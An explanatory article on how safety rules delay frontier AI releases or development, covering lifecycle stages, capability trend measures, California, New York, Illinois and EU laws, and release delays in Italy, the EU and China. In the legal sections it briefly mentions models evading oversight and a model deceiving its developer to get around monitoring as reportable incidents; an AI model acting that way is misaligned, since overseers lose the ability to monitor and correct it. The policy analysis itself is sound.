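# Delaying frontier AI releases and slowing frontier AI progress

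## What a safety rule can hold back

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have at times held such models back on safety grounds. Some of their rules delay public access to a finished model. Others limit the training, computing power ("compute") or research that would produce the next one. A six-week delay in public access and a six-week pause in training can have very different effects on the abilities of the best models, the benefits people get from AI, and the standing of the company or country that has to wait.

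Critics of safety rules argue that AI could speed up medical research and improve care, so when a rule delays it, some people die whom it would have saved, and nobody counts these deaths because nobody sees the cause. The critics call them the "invisible graveyard", an idea that began with the approval of medicines. The number of deaths can be estimated by multiplying lives saved per day by days of delay, counting only the days by which the life-saving use itself arrives later. A hold on a chatbot's public release might not affect a drug laboratory's work, whereas a halt to training might delay every later model. Some supporters of restraint accept that delay does real harm. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, wants society to be able to slow AI development when safety requires it, and he includes delayed benefits to people alive today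 among the drawbacks.

### The stages of a model's life

Work on a model starts with research, in which staff test ideas in small experiments. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. The developer's own staff and systems then start using the model, which is called internal deployment. A limited release gives access to selected outside organisations, and a public release gives it to everyone else. Adoption by people, firms and public services, which economists call diffusion, comes last and can take years.

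A rule can attach at any of these points, and other work usually carries on around it.

| Stage | What a rule there might require | What can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A limit on compute for experiments | Sale and use of existing models |
| Pretraining | A cap on compute, or permission before a run starts | Research, and further RL on older models |
| Reinforcement learning | A pause until safeguards meet a standard | Research, and pretraining of the next model |
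| Internal deployment | Safety tests before staff may use the model | Research with older models |
| Limited release | Vetting of the outside organisations | All work inside the developer |
| Public release | Tests, published reports or official approval | All work inside the developer, and use by chosen partners |
| Adoption | Approval for a particular use, such as diagnosis | Every earlier stage, and all other uses |

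One model can be at two stages at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that on the same day the company released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

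The more a developer's research relies on AI, the more it loses when it cannot use a new model internally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These figures come from the company itself, some are answers to hypothetical questions, and OpenAI stresses that people are still central to the work. They do suggest that a ban on internal use would now slow research noticeably, whereas a ban on public release alone would let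 researchers keep using the agents.

### Release delay and development delay

A release delay postpones public access to a model that the developer has already trained. A development delay postpones or limits the training, compute or research that produces new models. A development delay nearly always delays release as well, because a model must be trained before it can be released. A release delay has a weaker effect on development. The developer may lose revenue and move some engineers to safety testing, but its training runs can continue.

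Rules on internal deployment are harder to classify because their effect depends on which uses they restrict. A government or company might impose a waiting period during which developers may not use a new model to make future models more capable. This delays development, even if the public can already use the model. A rule that only kept the model from the developer's sales staff would hardly affect development.

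Public releases are convenient to regulate because everyone can see them, while research inside a company is much harder to observe. Carlsmith sees compute as a significant source of leverage for restraining development, because frontier research and training need a lot of it and it comes from a very specific supply chain.

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. It grows when the developer holds back a release but keeps improving its models. If the developer's best internal model improves by *r* points a year on some scale, and the public gets nothing new for *d* days, the gap widens by *r* × *d*/365 points. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats a wide gap as a danger in its own right. The essay also does not count a limited release as a public one, on the guess that access for a few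 partners brings only a small part of the benefit of a public release.

Outsiders rarely get to see how large the gap is. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an unusual chance to look in the autumn of 2026, when a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The company had finished training three models between July and October that it had not released at the time of the study, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With internal models included, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds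 better AI.)

The estimate is imprecise. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that its visitors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

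### Three outcomes, and how much of a delay reaches each

The capability frontier is the ability of the best model that exists, whether or not the public can use it. A hold on one developer affects the frontier only if that developer had the best model or was about to build it.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, so more people could now notice a late release. But a new model's higher test scores take time to turn into useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its own capability ranking.

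Which developer leads, and by how much, can change within weeks. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on that ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. All three companies then released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November. In a field this close, a developer can lose first place by holding a release even briefly. A developer with a clear lead has more time, and Carlsmith calls spending that time on safety "burning a lead". Holding a release can even protect a lead, because competitors cannot use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs.

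Pass-through is the number of days by which a capability or benefit is delayed for each day of delay imposed. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and would release it that day, but a rule requires six weeks of safety tests first. The public gets the model on 12 April, 42 days late, so pass-through to public access is 42/42, or 1. The developer's staff use the model during the tests, and the next training run goes ahead, but its engineers lose two days setting up the tests. The next model is therefore two days late, and pass-through to it is 2/42, or about 0.05.

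Other people's decisions change these numbers. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model on 15 March. Users who are willing to switch products wait 14 days for that level of ability instead of 42, so their pass-through drops to a third. A hospital that signs software contracts once a year, in June, loses no time. If its deadline is 31 March instead, the delay makes it wait another year, and pass-through is nearly 9. Anyone who estimates lives lost using 42 days for every outcome is assuming a pass-through of 1.

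### What six weeks of frontier progress amounts to

Pass-through gives a number of days. Turning days into lost capability takes a rate of progress, and two yardsticks are in common use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four of them, and statistically estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several. According to Globaia, which charts the index, the scale is linear but arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index.

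Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. The newest record is higher than the trend implied. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. That is a gain of 24 points over GPT-5 in 15 months, or about 19 points a year, though a rate based on two models is weaker evidence than a trend fitted to many.

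The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) describes an original trend in which the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Estimates from 2026 put the doubling time lower. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), gave roughly four months. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/*T* over *d* days. Over six weeks, with a four-month doubling time, that factor is 2 to the power 42/122, or about 1.27.

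| Yardstick and pace | One week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 14 points a year | 0.27 points | 1.6 points |
| Index, 15 points a year | 0.29 points | 1.7 points |
| Index, 19 points a year (GPT-5 to Fable 5.2) | 0.37 points | 2.2 points |
| Horizon, doubling every seven months | 2% longer | 15% longer |
| Horizon, doubling every four months | 4% longer | 27% longer |

A reasonable working estimate for six weeks of progress is about 1.7 index points, or a 27% longer horizon. This is an average, and progress comes in steps. GPT-5.5 Pro beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.2 points after seven weeks in the spring of 2026, and the next record-holder, Claude Fable 5, added only 0.8 points almost seven weeks later. The estimate is also smaller than the error in any one measurement, so nobody could detect a six-week hold from a single model's score. Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to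 165.8. METR's upper bound for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both yardsticks overstate what AI can do in real work, where tasks are messier than in tests. He points out that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's internal agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, users lose less from a six-week delay than the 27% figure suggests.

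Both measures mostly follow public models. Epoch plots its index by release date, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its measurements as covering public frontier models. A release delay can therefore flatten the charted trend while the developer's own models keep improving. The world loses the full 1.7 points only if no developer anywhere builds a model better than the best existing one during the six weeks. In the invented example, where the next model slips by two days, the loss is less than a tenth of a point.

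## Which stage the frontier AI laws regulate

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law on frontier AI that requires developers to assess risks, publish what they find and notify the authorities by certain points. Those points fall at different stages of a model's life, so the laws could cause different kinds of delay. None of the laws requires a developer to wait a fixed time or get an official's approval before training or releasing a model.

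### California before and after the 2024 veto

California's legislature first tried to regulate the start of training. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut everything down promptly, including the training, and implement a written safety protocol.

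The bill also covered use inside the company. If there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, the developer could not have released it or used it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. That ban seems to include using the model for research on the next one, since the training exception covers only the model itself. The protocol also had to address the possibility that one model might help create another in a dangerous way. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without an official licensing each training run, and the state's attorney general could have sued the developer.

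The governor vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Both bills came from state senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but requires nothing before a training run starts. Its main duty applies at release. A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified frontier model.

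Every frontier developer must include basic facts in this report, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

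The California Legislature defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, but giving business partners access for their own work does. A limited release to such partners therefore triggers the report. A later public release requires a new report only if the developer has substantially modified the model, so this duty cannot explain a long wait between the two releases.

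SB 53 regulates internal use more lightly. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public does not see these summaries, and staff can start using a model before the developer sends one.

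The act could still delay a model indirectly, because a large developer must comply with its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company whose framework promises not to use or release a model until certain safeguards are ready would break the law by going ahead without them. The company can change that promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that wants to avoid delay also has reason to promise little.

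### A filing in New York and an audit in Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original version required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to give those protocols to the authorities (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's wording (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The report is due at or before deployment, and summaries of risk from internal use are due every three months unless the developer and the state office agree on another schedule.

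In New York, a large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Read literally, this is a condition for training, but the statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. It does not cover model safety, and the act describes no review that the developer must pass. A filing lasts two years unless the details or the model's ownership change, so a developer can start several training runs under one filing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so the duty may become heavier.

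*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose such obligations on large developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a report at deployment, summaries of the risk from internal use, and a filing like New York's. Developers need the filing from 1 January 2027 and must renew it each year.

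From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws, neither of which requires an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and reports. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. The auditor cannot stop a release, and a developer could release several models between audits. An unfavorable audit could still lead a developer to test its next model for longer.

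All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, even if only the developer's staff have access to the model. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. None of the three requires the developer to stop using the model in the meantime.

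### European notice during training

The EU AI Act has the clearest duty that can apply during training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", broadly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notice can be required before the threshold is met because developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute before starting them, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

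Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model for four months, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and starts that day. At a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold around 25 March. But the company knew on 1 March that this would happen, so its notice is due by 15 March, and training continues throughout.

The notice is not an application for permission. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* explains that the provider can contest the classification and that the Commission can designate a model without having been notified of it. Classification brings further duties, including evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity, but it does not let the Commission decide whether the run may continue. Later, under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. This is the closest any of the four laws comes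 to a power to block.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duty during training depends on what it plans to do with the model. The Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, and excludes models they use for research, development or prototyping before that. A company may have to give notice months before release if it trains a model for sale in Europe, but may have no duty if it keeps an equally capable model for its own research.

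| Law | Trigger | Approval | Minimum wait | Reach into training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Start of training, then any use beyond training and evaluation | None | None | Protocol and shutdown ability before training; ban on internal use at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | Access for outside users | None | None | Framework covers internal use; risk summaries every three months |
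| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Access for outside users; a filing before developing or operating | None | None | As in California, plus the filing |
| Illinois SB 315 (filing from 2027, audits from 2028) | Access for outside users; a filing before developing or operating; yearly audit | None | None | As in New York, plus an audit of these duties |
| EU AI Act | Compute threshold met or foreseen; sale in the EU | None beforehand; the Commission can seek a restriction or recall | None | Notice can fall due during training; models used only for research excluded |

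### Publishing a report and blocking a release

A duty to publish a report delays a release only if the report is finished after the rest of the release work, and the delay is the time between the two. If both start when training ends, a report that takes 10 days causes no delay when testing and engineering take 30. If the law also required a 30-day wait after publication, the same developer would release the model 10 days late. If a regulator could block the release, the delay would depend on when the regulator decided, and the developer could not plan around it.

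For an established developer, *R* is probably small. The three state laws accept a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks that large developers usually publish at release anyway. The California Legislature found that the major developers already routinely published safety frameworks, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The laws let each large developer set its own approach to risk assessment and require no minimum length of testing. A company that had done little testing would have more to do, so its releases might come later.

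The state laws also give the authorities few ways to stop a release. California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, but the act mentions injunctions, which are court orders that can halt an activity, only for retaliation against whistleblowers. A developer could be fined for publishing a poor report and still keep selling its model.

### Whether the laws widen the internal-public gap

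In *Beware delaying public deployment*, the AI forecaster Eli Lifland lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among measures that have delayed public release or could do so. He worries that such policies keep the public further behind the developers, and thinks they may do more harm than good, though he says he is far from confident. He does not estimate how much delay any of the three laws has caused. His summary of SB 53 omits the words "or concurrently with", which allow a developer to publish its report on the day of release. For a company that already writes system cards, the law's direct effect on how far the public lags behind developers is probably close to zero.

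His concern is more convincing as a point about incentives. Under the state laws, a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it keeps inside the company, and the authorities may learn of the model's risks only from a confidential summary up to three months later. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 index points a year, frontier models improve by about 3.5 points in that time. A developer with embarrassing test results could avoid publishing them by keeping the model for its own research. But it would give up the revenue from selling the model, which would be a large loss for a flagship product in a close race. The incentive could matter more for a model the company was already unsure about selling.

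Lifland recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. SB 1047 came closer to this than the laws that followed it, because its ban applied to internal use as well as release.

There is little evidence that these laws have delayed releases. The New York and Illinois duties start in 2027 and 2028, so they have not yet held up a release. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and releases still came quickly that November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, within ten days of new flagship models from Google and OpenAI. Any of these models might have come out a few days earlier without the law, but measuring that would require knowing when each was otherwise ready, and developers rarely publish such dates. The 2026 delays that Lifland describes had other causes. Anthropic chose to withhold Claude Mythos, and the US government restricted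 Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. Delay in Europe is easier to observe, because a company can release a model elsewhere first and anyone can compare the two dates.

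## Releases held back in Italy, the European Union and China

Since 2023, people in Italy, the wider European Union and China have lost access to AI chatbots or received them late, while the companies that make them kept training new models. Economists have studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT most closely because it began suddenly, lasted four weeks and applied only in Italy. Late launches across the EU show how long disputes over privacy or competition law can delay a product. China requires official approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public, so its record might also show whether regulating releases slows development.

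### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI found a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then ordered the company to limit its processing of personal data from people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). The dispute was about privacy rather than dangerous abilities, and OpenAI continued its research in the United States.

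Hardly anyone expected the ban, and people in neighbouring countries kept the service. Economists could therefore estimate the ban's effect by subtracting the change elsewhere after 31 March from the change in Italy over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. The estimate is valid only if nothing else affected Italy alone during that period.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a finished version of a program on an average day. In Italy, that figure fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban. The claim that Italian programmers' output fell by half, the study's best-known result, rests on this drop.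 Broader measures of these users' output showed no significant change, nor did the output of users who listed no organisation. The fall in publications had disappeared by the third working day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the ban. They found no overall effect on the amount or quality of code. The daily chance that a user resolved an "issue", which is a reported bug or request, fell by about a third from a base of 1.4%, but this result weakens after correcting for the many outcomes tested.

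More surprisingly, less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. Their daily chance of producing any code rose from 23% to about 25%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The economists suggest that these programmers had been losing time to wrong answers they could not spot, but cannot rule out that ChatGPT had simply distracted them. The effect peaked after two days and then shrank.

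In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four during it and four after. Italian users' output, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT came back. Over 20 working days, a 6.4% drop comes to about 1.3 days of work per programmer. If that work was delayed rather than lost, pass-through to programmers' output was about 0.06 days of delay per day of the ban. The average includes people who never used ChatGPT, so regular users probably lost more.

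Output fell by about 8% in the first week of the ban and 7% in the fourth, with no clear change in between. The fourth week contained Italy's Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians may have taken the Monday off as well. The study adjusts for official holidays but could not adjust for that extra day off. It also reports that ChatGPT raises "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. But that figure compares the weeks before and after the ban, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban.

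The two GitHub studies contradict each other on beginners, since Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised output most among the least experienced. The studies use different periods, comparison countries and measures of output, and any of these could explain the conflict. The ban seems to have reduced output among programmers as a whole by between 0% and 6%, and any loss ended when the ban did or earlier.

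### How Italians got round the ban

A virtual private network (VPN) lets someone in Italy appear to be in another country, and guides to using one for ChatGPT soon appeared online. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs by 52 points, on a scale of 100, on Monday 3 April, the first working day it was in force. The effect faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also rose, but only through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. About 9% more Italians used those over the week. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, so they could not measure how many people got back into ChatGPT.

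Programmers could also switch tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, though Google had not yet launched it in the EU. The GitHub results therefore measure the effect of losing one chatbot on people who were unusually good at replacing it. A ban on every AI tool, or on a tool with no close substitute, could do much more harm.

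Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so office workers may have had fewer ways around the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies, each matched with a similar company elsewhere in the EU or in the UK. During the ban, shares of Italian companies in industries that could use AI heavily, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse than those of other Italian companies, relative to the same comparison among the matched companies. Younger and smaller companies also did worse than older and larger ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

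Four weeks without a chatbot could not plausibly cost a company anywhere near 9% of its value. Share prices depend on expected profits over many years, and the exposed companies did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The economists suggest that the ban may have made investors doubt the long-run prospects of AI-dependent companies in Italy. If so, the fall reflects fear of future regulation more than the loss of a tool, and it is not a good estimate of what a day's access to AI is worth.

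The results for financial analysts are easier to interpret. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who followed the same Italian companies, so news about a company affected both groups alike. The likelihood that an analyst in Italy issued a forecast in a given month fell by 10.9%. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds evidence on the cause from software that detects AI-written text. The software indicated that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban, and performance dropped more among those whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted. Forecasts also became less accurate. Some professionals therefore relied on ChatGPT enough, four months after its launch, for a ban to affect their work.

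### Late launches in the European Union

The other EU countries kept ChatGPT but waited for many other products.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Wait | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months | Privacy questions from the Irish regulator |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 10 months | None at launch |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Privacy dispute over training on users' posts |
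| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | Spring 2025 (iPhone) | About 5 months | Competition law |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees Google for the EU because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. In June 2023 the commission complained that Google had not sent it supporting documents, a detailed briefing or an assessment of Bard's effects on privacy, as Brinkmann (2023) reports in *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*. Google then missed its planned June launch, according to AFP's *Google launches ChatGPT rival Bard in EU, Brazil* (2023), and opened Bard to Europeans on 13 July. The commission told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that Google had become more transparent and changed some of its controls in the meantime.

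The EU launch was planned for June and happened on 13 July, so the documented delay is between two and six weeks, much shorter than the four months in the table. Google had chosen to start elsewhere in March, possibly because it expected trouble in Europe, but a company may also launch in stages to test or translate a product. Brazil got Bard on the same day as the EU. The UK got it earlier, although its data protection law is nearly the same as the EU's, so the regulator in charge may matter as much as the text of the law.

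Meta's assistant had the longest delay. It reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. In June 2024 the Irish commission asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta replied that it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being. In this case a privacy rule did affect training, because it limited which data Meta could use. Meta could still train on other data, and it released several new models during the delay.

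Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their products to competitors. It argued that compliance could put users' privacy and security at risk, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*. A company in a dispute with a regulator has reason to present its own decision as forced by the law, so Apple's explanation is only partial evidence of the cause. Lagercrantz, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, observes that most companies find the European market too lucrative to avoid and end up accepting its rules.

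Delayed releases are less common than the best-known cases may suggest. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of them, about 41 models, reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, caused most of the delays that were due to regulation. The study found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any model, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for less than a year when the data ended. The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and it relies on public sources, which may not reveal a company's real reasons.

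Markeviciute (2025), in *Consumer waiting game*, reports longer delays, with major technology products typically reaching the EU three to five months after the United States. Both claims can be true, because a developer may offer a model to European programmers immediately but hold back a search feature or phone assistant that runs on it. Google's AI Overviews, which put AI-written answers above search results, arrived nine months late and at first in only eight of the 27 member states, according to Euronews (2025). Counting models misses such delays, but looking only at prominent products leaves out all the models that arrived on time.

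Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, describes the GovAI findings as evidence that privacy rules stall the adoption of AI. That goes further than the 11% figure can support, because the figure is a share of models, not of users or working hours. A European who wanted a chatbot in May 2023 could use ChatGPT while waiting for Bard, and most people who lacked Meta AI in WhatsApp could open a competitor's app, so they waited little or not at all for AI of similar ability. People who would only have tried AI because it appeared in an app they already used waited longer.

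The Italian results do not fill this gap because they come from people who lost a tool they had already built into their work, whereas a late launch keeps a tool from people who have yet to learn it. Late users might catch up within weeks, or stay behind because others have had more practice. Privacy and consumer groups also dispute that Europeans are missing out, and some products, including Bard, changed during the wait. An estimate of the harm from delay should subtract any value those changes added.

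### Approval before release in China

Unlike the American and European laws on frontier AI, China's rules can require official approval before release. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 covers providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include a general chatbot. These providers must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for a security assessment. They must also register their algorithms under earlier rules (Library of Congress, 2023). An April 2023 draft would have required the assessment for every provider that served the public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the final version as more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging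 innovation.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model, give it to its own researchers and use it to build the next one before applying for approval. Because of this exemption, the rule delays releases but has little effect on development, although a company that expects to need approval may steer its training towards answers that censors will accept.

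The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. At first only invited testers and some business customers could use it. Baidu opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the government had approved it. The public had waited 168 days, and the new measures had been in force for the last 16. The earlier wait was probably due partly to uncertainty about what the government would demand, and partly to ordinary testing and a shortage of computing power. Baidu kept developing the underlying model throughout, and announced a stronger version, Ernie 3.5, in June.

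Several of Baidu's Chinese competitors opened their chatbots at about the same time, so the wait for approval did little to change which company led in China. The wait affected users more, because ChatGPT was not available there and few people had a legal substitute of similar quality. Pass-through to the public was therefore probably closer to 1 than for Europeans who waited for Bard.

### Whether approval held back Chinese capability

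Chinese models still trail American ones after three years of approvals. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the gap between them and the best American models had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. At a pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's capabilities index, seven months equals about eight points. It is unclear how much of that gap, if any, comes from the approval rule.

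Part of the gap may come from waiting for approval, since Epoch AI measures it by release dates. If a Chinese developer finishes a model in March and gets approval in May, the measured gap is two months longer than the gap in what the developers can build. American companies also hold finished models for a time before release, which makes the measured gap shorter. Without the dates when training ended on both sides, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

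US chip controls affect AI development in China more directly than the approval rule does. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, ten months before the rule took effect. A shortage of chips limits the size of training runs and the number of experiments, so it could account for a gap of this size by itself. Attributing the whole gap to the approval rule would overstate the rule's effect.

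Two other practices narrow the gap and could hide harm caused by the approval rule. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which lets competitors copy good ideas and build on finished work. Meta also published the weights of its Llama models, and Chinese companies used them. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, to gain some of its abilities at a fraction of the original cost. A Chinese company that loses a month to paperwork can make up some of the time by learning from American models that are already public.

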